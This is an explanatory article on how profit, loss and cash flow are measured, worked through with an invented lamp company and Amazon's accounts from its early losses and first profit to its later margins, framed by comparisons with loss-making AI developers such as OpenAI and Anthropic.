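# Amazon's years of losses and the comparison with loss-making AI companies

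## What do profit, loss and cash flow mean in a company's accounts?

Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, opened its website in July 1995 and lost money in every year before 2003. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $28.1 billion from its operations, and its operating margin of 13.9% of sales was the highest in its history (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop large AI models, both run at a loss, and people who expect AI companies to become profitable often cite Amazon's history to argue that these losses need not worry anyone. Rory McDonald, who teaches business at the University of Virginia, calls Amazon "the counterexample everyone reaches for" in *When good money goes bad* (2026). In Not Boring's *Bad Analogies*, the newsletter writer Packy McCormick retells a typical exchange in which one person objected that none of OpenAI's lines of business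 made a profit, and another replied, "You could have said the same thing about Amazon!" Neither McDonald nor McCormick accepts the argument as it stands.

Whether a company "lost money" can depend on the measure used. Published accounts contain several measures of profit and cash, and a company can have a bad year on one and a good year on another even if every entry is accurate. A small example with round numbers shows the differences.

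### One year at an invented company

Tern Lamps is an invented company. Its founders start it on 1 January with $100,000 of their own money and a $200,000 bank loan at 5% interest, and spend the whole $300,000 on a packing machine that will last five years. Over the year, Tern buys lamps for $600,000 and sells them all for $1 million in cash. By 31 December it has paid its suppliers $450,000 and still owes them $150,000. Its staff earn $300,000, made up of $220,000 in wages and $80,000 in new Tern shares. Rent and advertising cost $60,000. Tern also pays $10,000 in interest and owes no tax.

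US companies must prepare their published accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). These rules require a company to match each year's sales with the costs of making them, whether or not cash has changed hands yet. The table compares Tern's costs with its cash payments.

| Thousands of dollars | Counted in profit | Cash in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lamps | −600 | −450 |
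| Staff | −300 | −220 |
| Rent and advertising | −60 | −60 |
| Machine | −60 | −300 |
| Interest | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −30 | −40 |

The columns differ on the lamps, the staff and the machine. Tern has sold all the lamps, so their full cost counts as an expense this year, even though some bills remain unpaid. Tern gave its staff shares worth $80,000 in return for work, which is an expense (stock-based compensation) even though it took no cash. Tern paid for the machine at once but will use it for five years, so it charges one fifth of the price, $60,000, to each year. Spreading an asset's cost like this is called depreciation, or usually amortisation when the asset is intangible, such as a patent.

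The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, compares the income statement to a flight of stairs. Sales are at the top, and each step down subtracts another kind of cost. Operating income or loss is the result of running the business before interest, investment gains and losses, and tax. Tern has an operating loss of $20,000 after subtracting the cost of lamps, staff, rent, advertising and depreciation. Interest increases this to a net loss of $30,000. Net income or loss, the "bottom line", is what remains after every expense, gain, loss and tax that a company must count under GAAP.

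Tern's managers may prefer to add the $80,000 back to the operating loss, arguing that the shares used no cash, and announce an adjusted operating profit of $60,000. Many companies publish a similar figure that excludes costs of their choosing.

Operating cash flow is the cash that came in from running the business less the cash that went out. Tern received $1 million and paid $450,000 to suppliers, $220,000 in wages, $60,000 for rent and advertising and $10,000 to the bank, so its operating cash flow was $260,000. Companies usually calculate it by starting with the net result and undoing whatever did not involve cash. Tern would start with its loss of $30,000 and add back $60,000 of depreciation, $80,000 of share pay and $150,000 of unpaid bills, which again makes $260,000. This figure leaves out the $300,000 Tern spent on its machine, because the cash flow statement lists purchases of long-lived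 assets (capital expenditure) separately, under investing. Free cash flow is operating cash flow less capital expenditure. For Tern that is $260,000 less $300,000, an outflow of $40,000.

A journalist could therefore truthfully write that Tern lost $30,000, that it made $60,000, that its operations brought in $260,000 in cash, or that it burned through $40,000.

### What happens to the gaps over time

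Suppose the second year repeats the first, except that Tern needs no new machine. Tern pays the $150,000 it still owed from the first year and again leaves $150,000 of new bills unpaid in December, so this time it pays its suppliers $600,000.

| Thousands of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | −20 | −20 |
| Net income | −30 | −30 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 60 | 60 |
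| Operating cash flow | 260 | 110 |
| Free cash flow | −40 | 110 |

The business is no better or worse, yet free cash flow has swung by $150,000. If Tern goes on like this until the machine wears out, its net losses over the five years will total $150,000, while its free cash flow will total an inflow of $400,000. The machine does not contribute to this $550,000 difference, because its depreciation over its whole life equals its $300,000 purchase price. Of the difference, $150,000 is money that Tern still owes its suppliers and would have to pay if it stopped buying lamps.

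The other $400,000 is five years of share pay, and Tern's founders bear that cost. If the company began with 920,000 shares and gave its staff 80,000 new ones worth $1 each, the founders' stake fell from 100% in January to 92% in December. If Tern had paid its staff in cash instead, the operating loss would still have been $20,000, but there would have been no adjusted profit, and the first year's free cash outflow would have been $120,000.

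Some of the numbers also depend on estimates. If the managers had expected the machine to last three years, they would have charged $100,000 for it in the first year, and the net loss would have been $70,000 with the same cash in the bank. Such estimates matter for a company that owns a lot of equipment. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in 2026 that the company's data centres have useful lives of more than thirty years, and that its chips, servers and networking equipment have useful lives of five to six years.

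### The same gaps in real accounts

Investments can create just as large a gap between operating income and net income. If Tern had owned shares in another company and they had risen by $50,000, it would have reported a profit of $20,000 before tax on an unchanged operating loss. Amazon holds a large investment in Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion and net income of $62.6 billion, because the net figure included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from that investment. In the third quarter, the combined operating income of Amazon's three divisions rose by more than half from a year earlier, but net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) attributes the fall to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the 2025 quarter.

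Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to the end of September 2026. Its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier, mainly because of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon had a record operating margin but was spending about $211 billion on property and equipment, more than its operations brought in. Jassy says this is because Amazon's cloud division pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, so when it grows quickly, its payments rise before its income does.

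Timing may well be the reason, but a business that should never have bought the equipment would show the same pattern for a while. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, illustrated this with an invented company in Amazon's *2004 Letter to Shareholders*. An entrepreneur buys a $160 million machine that carries passengers and lasts four years. It earns $10 million in its first year after $40 million of depreciation. The entrepreneur keeps adding machines, and sales and profit double every year. After four years the company has reported a total profit of $150 million, but its total free cash flow is negative $530 million.

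That outflow does not by itself make the business a bad one, since the machines bought in the fourth year have three more years to run. Each machine returns $50 million in cash a year, or $200 million over its life. But because that money arrives over four years, an investor who could earn 12% a year elsewhere would value it at only about $152 million on the day of purchase, less than the machine costs. Bezos concluded that no rate of growth could make the company worth running. To judge whether negative free cash flow is a good or bad sign, an outsider needs to know what each machine, or each data centre, will bring in over its life.

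### Who sets the rules and who checks the accounts

A company cannot choose its own definition of net income. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private not-for-profit organisation established in 1973, sets GAAP, according to UM-Flint's library guide *FASB*. Listed companies must follow its rules because the SEC recognises them. Congress acknowledged this arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC reaffirmed the board's role in April 2003, according to the SEC Historical Society.

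Management prepares the accounts. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002) explains that an auditor, who must be an independent certified public accountant, then examines them and gives a written opinion on whether they comply with GAAP in all material respects. Auditors inspect records, observe, make inquiries and seek confirmations. According to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, they aim for a high level of certainty that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A clean audit of Tern would support its reported GAAP loss of $30,000, but the auditor would give no opinion on whether selling lamps was a good idea.

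Private companies in the United States seldom publish full accounts. But to sell shares to the public, a company must first register the sale with the SEC unless an exemption applies, according to an SEC bulletin for investors. The company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which must be given to everyone who buys or is offered the shares. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), it must describe the business, its finances and its risks, and include audited financial statements. Anthropic is going through this process. In a filing of 2 November 2026, it reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026).

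### Why companies publish adjusted figures as well

Amazon was an early and open user of adjusted profit, then called "pro forma" profit. For the last quarter of 2001, Amazon (2002) announced a pro forma operating profit of $59 million, alongside a GAAP operating profit of $15 million and a GAAP net profit of $5 million. The pro forma figure excluded stock-based compensation, restructuring costs and the amortisation of goodwill and other intangibles. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. Amazon said it reported pro forma figures because management used them to measure the progress of the business.

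That reason can be fair. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about $80.7 billion, of which some $72 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) and other financing instruments. Those changes used no cash, so anyone who wants to know what it costs to run Anthropic has good reason to set them aside. The case for excluding share pay is weaker, because staff earn it every year and would want wages in its place. Another popular measure, EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), leaves out the cost of equipment altogether. Tern's EBITDA would be $40,000, or $120,000 with share pay also removed.

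The SEC has monitored the spread of non-GAAP figures for two decades and has said that they can mislead investors, according to Free Writings' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025). Companies may still publish them under conditions that SEC staff explain in *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021). A company must give the nearest GAAP figure at least equal prominence and show how it got from one to the other. The staff may object if it removes normal, recurring cash costs of running the business, or removes one-off charges but keeps one-off gains. Share pay uses no cash, so removing it does not fall under the staff's example of recurring cash costs. The staff now also object to "pro forma" as a label for ordinary adjusted profit.

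Free cash flow is a non-GAAP measure with no uniform definition. The staff warn companies not to present it as money they are free to spend, because it usually leaves out debt repayments. Tern had $110,000 of free cash flow in its second year, which would not have been enough to repay its $200,000 bank loan. Companies also cannot report free cash flow per share in their filings, although Bezos opened the 2004 letter by naming it as Amazon's "ultimate financial measure".

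Auditors do little to check adjusted figures. When the figures appear in the same document as the audited accounts, auditors read them and consider whether they are materially inconsistent with those accounts, according to *The Role of Auditors in Company-Prepared Information* by the CAQ, an American body that represents audit firms.

Taxable income is profit as tax law measures it, and it can differ widely from net income. Economic profit is accounting profit minus the return that investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk.

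## How much did Amazon lose before its first profit, and what was that profit made of?

Between its founding in 1994 and the end of September 2001, Amazon lost about $2.87 billion. In the next three months it earned a net profit of $5 million, but it would have lost money if the euro had not fallen. It lost money again in 2002 and had its first profitable year in 2003.

The table's figures up to 2001 come from Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*, which gives operating and net results from 1997 and cash flows from 1999. The later cash flows come from an Amazon results announcement (2004), and the later sales and net results come from Multichannel Merchant's *Financial Reports*.

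| Millions of dollars | Sales | Operating result | Net result | Operating cash flow | Accumulated losses at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | 16 (1996 only) | – | −6.5 | – | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 148 | −33 | −31 | – | 38 |
| 1998 | 610 | −109 | −125 | – | 162 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | −606 | −720 | −91 | 882 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | −864 | −1,411 | −130 | 2,293 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | −412 | −567 | −120 | 2,861 |
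| 2002 | 3,930 | – | −149 | 174 | 3,010 |
| 2003 | 5,260 | – | 35 | 392 | 2,975 |

The loss for the first years is the accumulated loss at the end of 1998 minus the losses of 1997 and 1998. The totals for 2002 and 2003 come from adding those years' results to the 2001 total.

Amazon made its first quarterly profit in the fourth quarter of 2001 and its first annual profit in 2003, with losses in between, and people sometimes confuse the two. E-Commerce Times' *Amazon Posts First Full-Year Profit* also mentions a small profit in the fourth quarter of 2002, which came to $2.7 million. Both of these early profits came in the Christmas quarter, when retailers sell most. Amazon had its first back-to-back quarterly profits in the second half of 2003, according to RTÉ's *Amazon clears first annual profit*. That year's profit still depended on Christmas, because Amazon lost a combined $38 million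 in the first three quarters and made $73 million in the fourth.

### What the loss of 2000 consisted of

Amazon's worst year before its first profit was 2000, when it lost $1.41 billion on sales of $2.76 billion. Less than a quarter of that loss came from buying, selling and delivering goods.

| Parts of the 2000 loss | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Running costs in excess of gross profit | 317 |
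| Stock-based compensation | 25 |
| Amortisation of goodwill and other intangibles | 322 |
| Write-downs of acquired businesses and other assets, and related costs | 200 |
| **Operating loss** | **864** |
| Interest paid, less interest earned | 90 |
| Losses on stakes in other internet companies | 447 |
| Other expenses | 10 |
| **Net loss** | **1,411** |

Gross profit is sales less the cost of the goods sold, including shipping. Amazon's gross profit was $656 million, and its running costs were $973 million. It spent $415 million of that on warehouses and customer service, $269 million on technology and website content, $180 million on marketing and $109 million on administration.

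The resulting shortfall of $317 million, before share pay, acquisition costs and interest, came mainly from Amazon's expansion into new product lines and new countries. Electronics, tools and kitchenware lost $270 million on sales of $484 million, and the British, German, French and Japanese sites together lost $145 million. The American books, music and video business made a profit of $71 million, and services for other companies made a profit of $27 million. The figures for each business depend on how Amazon divided its shared costs.

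Most of the amortisation and write-downs came from purchases Amazon made in 1999. It issued $774 million of shares that year to buy companies and minority stakes, and spent another $370 million in cash on stakes. Most of the $322 million came from goodwill on the companies it bought outright, which Amazon spread over later years. At the end of 2000 Amazon also concluded that four of the businesses, including the web-traffic company Alexa Internet and the auction site Livebid, were together worth $184 million less than its books showed.

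When Amazon held a minority stake that gave it significant influence over a company, usually 20% to 50%, it recorded its share of the company's losses until the investment's book value reached zero. These losses totaled $305 million. In 1999, for example, Amazon paid $60 million in cash for a stake in Kozmo.com, a delivery company. By the end of 2000, its share of Kozmo's losses had used up the whole $60 million, and Kozmo closed the following April. Amazon also marked down its other minority stakes by $189 million, and gains of $46 million offset part of that.

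In 2000, Amazon's operations used $130 million in cash, and it spent another $135 million on equipment and software. This free cash outflow of $265 million was less than a fifth of the net loss. Most of the rest was also a real loss to shareholders. They had paid for acquisitions and stakes a year earlier, partly in cash and partly by giving up a share of the company, and in its 2000 accounts Amazon recognized that much of what they had bought was worth little.

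### Why Bezos accepted losses

In his letter to shareholders for 1997, Amazon's first year as a listed company, Bezos had written that if Amazon had to choose between making its GAAP accounts look good and maximising the present value of its future cash flows, "we'll take the cash flows". Present value is what a future sum is worth today, given that money received later is worth less. Amazon has attached the letter to its later annual letters. In the letter for 2001, Bezos argued that a share is a claim on part of a company's future cash flows, so anyone who knew those flows and the future number of shares would have a very good idea of the share's value today.

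Bezos argued that Amazon should grow because scale would lower the cost of each parcel. Its software, warehouses and head office cost roughly the same whether it shipped one million parcels or two, so each additional sale spread those costs further. Amazon could then cut prices and attract more customers. Bezos also expected market leadership to bring higher profitability and better returns on invested capital.

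In the letter, Bezos wrote that some bold investments would fail, that Amazon would measure the results and drop programmes with poor returns, and that it would balance growth against long-term profitability. He also said that Amazon would go on paying its staff more in options and less in cash, which saved cash at the other shareholders' expense.

Amazon did poorly for several years by Bezos's own measure, cash flow. Its operations used cash in 1999, 2000 and 2001, even though customers usually paid Amazon before it had to pay its suppliers. In early 2001, a reader of the 1997 letter could not have told from the accounts whether Amazon was investing in future cash flows or selling goods too cheaply.

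### Who paid for the losses

Amazon first sold shares to the public in May 1997. That money and a $75 million loan helped it end the year with $125 million in cash and investments. After that it relied mostly on borrowing.

- In May 1998 it raised about $326 million by selling bonds due in 2008, on which it owed no cash interest until 2003. The buyers paid well below face value, and the unpaid interest added to the debt each year.
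- In February 1999 it borrowed $1.25 billion through convertible notes due in 2009, at 4.75% interest. Holders could exchange them for shares at about $78 each.
- In February 2000 it borrowed €690 million through convertible notes due in 2010, at 6.875%. From 2001, holders could exchange these for shares at about €85 each.

Convertible notes suit a fast-growing company because buyers accept less interest in return for a chance to own shares that may rise. If the shares rise, the holders convert and the company never repays the cash. Amazon's shares reached $91.50 in the first quarter of 2000 but had fallen as low as $5.97 by the third quarter of 2001. The holders then had no reason to convert, so Amazon still owed them the full amount plus interest. At the end of 2001 its long-term debt was $2.16 billion, and its interest expense for the year was $139 million.

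Before the euro notes reached the market, the rating agency Moody's found Amazon's latest results "difficult to interpret", because customer numbers and revenue had not accelerated even though Amazon had opened four new stores on its site before Christmas (Publishers Weekly, 2000).

The timing of the euro notes probably saved the company. They brought in about $665 million after costs, and Amazon held $1.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2000. Its operations used $407 million in the first three months of 2001, as it paid suppliers for the Christmas goods. Without the notes, and with the same spending otherwise, Amazon would have had well under $100 million left that spring, even counting the interest it would have saved.

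### Would Amazon run out of money?

In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a convertible bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, published a report that described Amazon's credit as "extremely weak and deteriorating". He calculated that over the previous 13 quarters the company had taken in about $2.9 billion in revenue and raised $2.8 billion from investors, or 95 cents for every dollar of sales. His main objection was that Amazon spent more cash on each item it sold than the sale brought in.

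*Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that Amazon's shares fell more than 19% that day, and that its 2009 convertible notes fell from about 75 cents to 58 cents per dollar of face value. The report was one cause, and another was a warning that day from the Morgan Stanley analyst Mary Meeker that Amazon's revenue might come in slightly below her estimates. Marie Menendez, a Moody's analyst, told Richtmyer that because Amazon had raised most of its early money through debt, its lenders had taken on "very equity-like risk". Moody's rated the notes Caa3, two notches above its lowest rating.

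Amazon's spokesman, Bill Curry, called the report "pure hogwash". Bezos told about a thousand people that the company had a billion dollars in cash and expected its operations to bring in more over the rest of the year, according to E-Commerce Times' *Angry Bezos Blasts Analyst Report*. Operations did bring in about $190 million from April to December 2000. But the gain came entirely from the Christmas quarter, and the payments to suppliers that followed in early 2001 used up more than twice that amount.

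The New York Society of Security Analysts (NYSSA) opened a forum in June 2000 on who was responsible for the information given to Amazon's investors (NYSSA, 2000). The forum invited Amazon to explain its cash flow projections at a meeting in February 2001. Two days before the meeting, Amazon's management decided not to take part, according to a letter from NYSSA to Bezos (NYSSA, 2001).

By then Suria had published a second report. Suria, Tung and Kim (2001), in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, argued that Amazon's cash balance was a misleading guide to its safety, because part of it was money that Amazon would soon have to pay out. They looked instead at working capital, which is what a company owns in cash, stock and other short-term assets less what it must pay within a year. At the end of 2000 Amazon had $1,361 million of such assets and owed $975 million, which left $386 million.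 Nine months earlier, just after the euro notes, the figure had been $704 million. For 2001 they expected Amazon to spend $440 million, made up of:

- $140 million of cash operating losses
- $130 million of interest
- $120 million of capital expenditure
- $50 million of restructuring payments

Suria and colleagues expected suppliers to notice Amazon's shrinking cash cushion and demand faster payment. Retailers depend on trade credit, receiving goods now and paying for them weeks later. A healthy retailer can run on its suppliers' money because it also has a bank credit line to fall back on, and Amazon had none. If suppliers shortened their terms, Amazon would have to pay them sooner, just as its cash was running low. A credit analysis prepared for the NYSSA forum and published by Shareholder Forum (2001) also treated the dispute as mainly about how suppliers would decide to lend.

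The forecast turned out to be far too pessimistic.

| Millions of dollars, 2001 | Forecast by Suria and colleagues | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Pro forma operating loss | 201 | 45 |
| Fall in money owed to suppliers | 230 | 44 |
| Capital expenditure | 125 | 50 |
| Cash and securities at year end | 125 | 997 |
| Working capital at year end | −38 | 287 |

The suppliers did not panic, so Amazon kept most of its trade credit. It also raised about $100 million by selling shares to America Online, the internet service company. Suria and colleagues had listed three developments that could prove them wrong: an end to cash operating losses, a large cut in capital expenditure, or new money from partners or the markets. To a large extent, all three happened. They had identified a real danger, since working capital fell by another $100 million and would have fallen by about twice that without the America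 Online money. But they misjudged how quickly Amazon could change course.

Accounts differ on what Suria predicted in June 2000. Curry said that Suria had expected Amazon to run out of cash by the end of 2000 and had "missed by $1.1 billion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenges Analyst Report* (2001). Suria and colleagues wrote that their concern had always been the first half of 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Amazon.com Tale Still Written in Red Ink*, Suria predicted that Amazon would run out early in 2001 unless it cut its spending, which it then started to do.

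Curry also called the second report "chock-full of errors". At least one of its claims is hard to believe. It states that Amazon made an operating profit of $12.9 million in the last quarter of 1997, but Amazon's gross profit for the whole year was only $28.8 million, and its operating loss was $32.6 million.

Bond investors' views were closer to Suria's than to Curry's. At the end of 2000, they valued Amazon's three main debts at about 40% of the amount owed. By the end of 2001, this had risen to about 54%, which still implied a considerable risk of default.

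### The cuts of 2001

In January 2001 Amazon announced that it would cut about 1,300 jobs, 15% of its workforce according to the Los Angeles Times. It closed a warehouse in Georgia and customer service centres in Seattle and The Hague, kept its Seattle warehouse for seasonal use only, and moved much of its technology to cheaper systems. Amazon recorded $182 million in restructuring costs, including $87 million for leases on buildings and equipment it no longer needed, $69 million for assets that had lost value, and only $15 million for redundancies. It paid $49 million of this in cash during 2001.

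It also aimed for a pro forma operating profit in the fourth quarter. Amazon's pro forma operating loss fell from $317 million in 2000 to $45 million in 2001. About $143 million of the improvement came from higher gross profit, because Amazon managed its inventory better, bought goods on better terms and earned commissions when other sellers used its site. The other $129 million came from lower running costs, which fell in every major category: warehouses and customer service, marketing, technology and administration.

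Amazon's sales growth slowed from 68% in 2000 to 13% in 2001, and sales of books, music and video in the United States fell slightly. The weak economy and Amazon's decision to balance growth against profit both contributed. In his letter for 2001, Bezos described four years of concentrating on growth, followed by almost two years spent "almost exclusively on lowering costs". Amazon's first profit therefore came after it had stopped putting growth first, at a time when new money was hard to raise.

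### The first profitable quarter, line by line

Amazon announced its fourth-quarter 2001 results on 22 January 2002. The table lists them from sales down to net profit. Amazon published the main totals, and the amounts marked "about" are differences between published figures.

| Fourth quarter of 2001 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales | 1,115 |
| Cost of goods sold | −841 |
| Running costs | −215 |
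| **Pro forma operating profit** | **59** |
| Share pay and amortisation | about −39 |
| Restructuring | −5 |
| **GAAP operating profit** | **15** |
| Net interest and other costs | about −24 |
| Other gains, mostly on the euro notes | 16 |
| Share of losses at other companies | about −2 |
| **GAAP net profit** | **5** |

The GAAP operating profit of $15 million means the business covered its running costs, share pay, amortisation and restructuring, at least in its busiest season. But it did not earn enough to also pay the interest on its debts, and the $16 million of other gains covered the shortfall. Amazon said in the announcement that it would have reported a net loss without the currency gain.

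The gain arose because Amazon keeps its accounts in dollars but had borrowed in euros. At the end of every quarter, it revalued the euro notes in dollars at the current exchange rate. If a euro costs 90.5 cents at the start of a quarter and 88 cents at the end, a debt of €615 million falls from about $557 million to about $541 million. Amazon then owes about $15 million less in dollars without having repaid any of the debt, and it records the difference as a gain. Amazon revalued €615 million of its €690 million debt this way, and had used a currency swap to protect itself against exchange-rate changes on the remaining €75 million.

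Gains of this kind are real in one sense, since Amazon could repay its lenders with fewer dollars if the exchange rate held. But the notes were not due until 2010, and the euro recovered long before then. In the fourth quarter of 2003, at the end of Amazon's first profitable year, currency movements reduced its result by $23 million, according to Neowin's *Amazon.com Posts First Annual Profit*.

The gain would not have counted towards profit under the rules that applied a year earlier. Until the end of 2000, Amazon set its euro debt against its euro investments and recorded currency changes on both directly in its balance sheet. This arrangement did not qualify under a new accounting standard that took effect on 1 January 2001, so Amazon began recording changes in the debt's value in its income statement.

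Amazon's low share price helped too. In early 2001 the company let employees exchange old options, whose exercise prices were far above the market price, for new ones at $13.375. Accounting rules then required it to record an expense whenever its shares rose above that price, but they ended the year below it. Amazon estimated that a price of $14.04 on 31 December would have meant a cumulative expense of $6.8 million, more than the quarter's profit.

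In its annual report, Amazon warned that the $5 million profit was not predictive of future results and "should not be viewed as a material positive event". For the first quarter of 2002, Amazon (2002) reported a net loss of $23 million, on sales that had dropped to $847 million after Christmas. Its operating profit of $2 million again did not cover its interest, even with another small gain on the euro notes.

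That result was still far better than the net loss of $234 million a year earlier, but roughly three quarters of the improvement came from lower restructuring charges and a change in accounting rules rather than from trading. The loss in early 2001 had included $114 million of restructuring and other charges and $49 million of goodwill amortisation. By early 2002, restructuring charges had fallen to $10 million. Goodwill amortisation had disappeared because, from 2002, US accounting rules had companies test goodwill for loss of value instead of writing it off gradually.

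Cash flow gives a better picture of Amazon's progress. Operations generated $349 million in the last quarter of 2001 and used about $240 million in the next, as Amazon paid its suppliers. Annual totals remove this seasonal swing. Operations generated $46 million over the twelve months to March 2002, after using more than $210 million over the previous twelve, so the business had started to generate cash before it earned a yearly profit.

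### The argument over pro forma profit

Investors paid more attention to the $59 million pro forma operating profit than to the $5 million net profit. Amazon's shares rose 24% that day, and one analyst called its performance "exceptionally impressive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Reports Its First Profit*. The same article called pro forma operating profit "a loose measure" that left out routine business expenses. Amazon replied to this kind of criticism by describing the excluded items as generally non-cash charges, one-time charges and items outside its operations.

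Amazon's description fits some of the exclusions better than others. Goodwill amortisation recorded the cost of companies that Amazon had bought earlier, mostly with shares, and did not affect what it earned from selling books in 2001. GAAP stopped counting it too in 2002. Restructuring costs are harder to dismiss, because Amazon paid $49 million in cash for them in 2001, expected to pay another $61 million in later years, and added a further charge in early 2002.

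The headline figure excluded interest too, although Amazon paid $112 million of it in cash during 2001. Amazon also published a pro forma net profit of $35 million for the quarter, which deducted interest but excluded the currency gain and the losses on stakes in other companies.

Stock-based pay was the largest omission, and most of it was missing from the GAAP figures as well. At the time, companies could leave the cost of most employee options out of their income statements if they disclosed an estimate in a note. Amazon counted only $5 million of stock-based compensation in 2001. It estimated in its annual report that including the value of options would have increased its 2001 net loss from $567 million to $963 million. The extra $396 million averages $99 million a quarter, more than the pro forma operating profit of $59 million. The estimate depends on a pricing formula, and the cost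 did not fall evenly over the year, but it makes a profit in that quarter look doubtful under any measure that counts the full cost of options.

Some of Amazon's revenue came from internet companies that paid in their own shares for advertising and other services on its site. Amazon valued the shares when it signed the contract and counted that value as revenue over the next one to three years, even if the shares later collapsed. Such revenue came to $79 million in 2000. When the shares lost value, Amazon recorded the loss among items that its pro forma figures left out, so those figures included the revenue from these deals but not the losses. SEC staff made informal inquiries about Amazon's accounting for some of its early partnerships. Amazon said that it had reviewed the accounting with its auditors and the SEC staff and believed it to be appropriate. By the last quarter of 2001 the effect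 was small, at about $5 million of revenue.

The GAAP operating profit of $15 million is probably the most useful of the quarter's figures because it includes restructuring and amortisation and leaves out the currency gain. It still omits most of the cost of options and covers a single Christmas season. Even so, it was an accurate sign of Amazon's direction, as the company made another operating profit in the next quarter and its operations generated $174 million in cash over 2002.

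The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required the SEC to write rules for pro forma figures, which it adopted in January 2003. One of them, Regulation G, required companies to reconcile any pro forma figure they published with GAAP. The SEC also tightened the conditions for using these figures in official filings, and its later staff guidance developed from those conditions. Amazon was already publishing a reconciliation in January 2002, so the main change for investors was that other companies had to do the same.

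Amazon changed the terms it used for profit during 2003. In January, Amazon (2003) forecast a "pro forma net profit" for the coming quarter. In its third-quarter announcement, Amazon (2003) forecast GAAP operating income and "consolidated segment operating income", a total for its business segments. CIO's *Amazon records first profitable year in its history* (2004) still used the old term, reporting a net profit of $73 million and a pro forma net profit of $125 million for the last quarter of 2003.

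## Why did Amazon report so little profit after 2003, and how did it pay for its growth?

Amazon made a net profit of $588 million in 2004 and $596 million in 2015, while its annual sales grew from $6.9 billion to $107 billion. It spent most of the extra income on warehouses, software staff, delivery, devices and cloud computing, and accounting rules made it count much of that spending as an expense straight away. Most of the cash for this growth came from Amazon's own operations, partly because customers paid Amazon weeks before Amazon paid its suppliers. From 2012 it also borrowed billions of dollars and leased much of its equipment.

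### Net profit from 2004 to 2025

The table combines five years of results from Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2008), an annual report filed with the SEC, with five from its *2014 Annual Report*. It leaves out 2008 and 2009, when Amazon earned about $1.5 billion in total.

| Millions of dollars | Sales | Operating income | Net income | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6,921 | 440 | 588 | 566 | 89 |
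| 2005 | 8,490 | 432 | 359 | 733 | 204 |
| 2006 | 10,711 | 389 | 190 | 702 | 216 |
| 2007 | 14,835 | 655 | 476 | 1,405 | 224 |
| 2010 | 34,204 | 1,406 | 1,152 | 3,495 | 979 |
| 2011 | 48,077 | 862 | 631 | 3,903 | 1,811 |
| 2012 | 61,093 | 676 | −39 | 4,180 | 3,785 |
| 2013 | 74,452 | 745 | 274 | 5,475 | 3,444 |
| 2014 | 88,988 | 178 | −241 | 6,842 | 4,893 |

The profits of 2004 and 2015 are less alike than they look, because a tax benefit from Amazon's earlier losses raised the 2004 figure above that year's operating income. Operating income rose about fivefold, from $440 million in 2004 to $2.2 billion in 2015, according to Amazon (2016). As a share of sales, it fell from 6.4% to 2.1%.

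Amazon made a net loss in only two years of this period, 2012 and 2014, and it made an operating profit in both. In 2012 its tax charge was $428 million, partly because losses at some foreign subsidiaries brought no tax relief. Without a $191 million loss on its stake in LivingSocial, a website that sold discount vouchers, it would still have made a small net profit that year. In 2014 operating income fell below the year's interest expense of $210 million.

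Amazon reported that its net income rose to $2.4 billion in 2016. Its only annual loss since then was $2.7 billion in 2022. Amazon reported operating income of $12.2 billion that year, but it also recorded a pre-tax loss of $12.7 billion on its large stake in Rivian, a maker of electric vans and trucks whose share price had collapsed. In 2026, by contrast, gains on Anthropic raised Amazon's net income.

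Operating income then tripled to $36.9 billion in 2023. Amazon reported that operating income was $80.0 billion in 2025 and that net income rose from $59.2 billion in 2024 to $77.7 billion in 2025.

### What the money went on

Amazon's profits were thinnest between 2012 and 2014, when its annual gross profit grew by $11.1 billion but its annual running costs grew by $11.6 billion.

| Millions of dollars | 2012 | 2014 | Change |
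|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 15,122 | 26,236 | 11,114 |
| Technology and content | −4,564 | −9,275 | −4,711 |
| Warehouses, customer service and payment processing | −6,419 | −10,766 | −4,347 |
| Marketing | −2,408 | −4,332 | −1,924 |
| Administration and other | −1,055 | −1,685 | −630 |
| Operating income | 676 | 178 | −498 |

Technology and content took the largest share of the increase. The category covers engineers, the staff who choose and describe products, and the cost of running computers. Amazon had earlier blamed spending in this category for most of a 10% fall in operating income in 2006.

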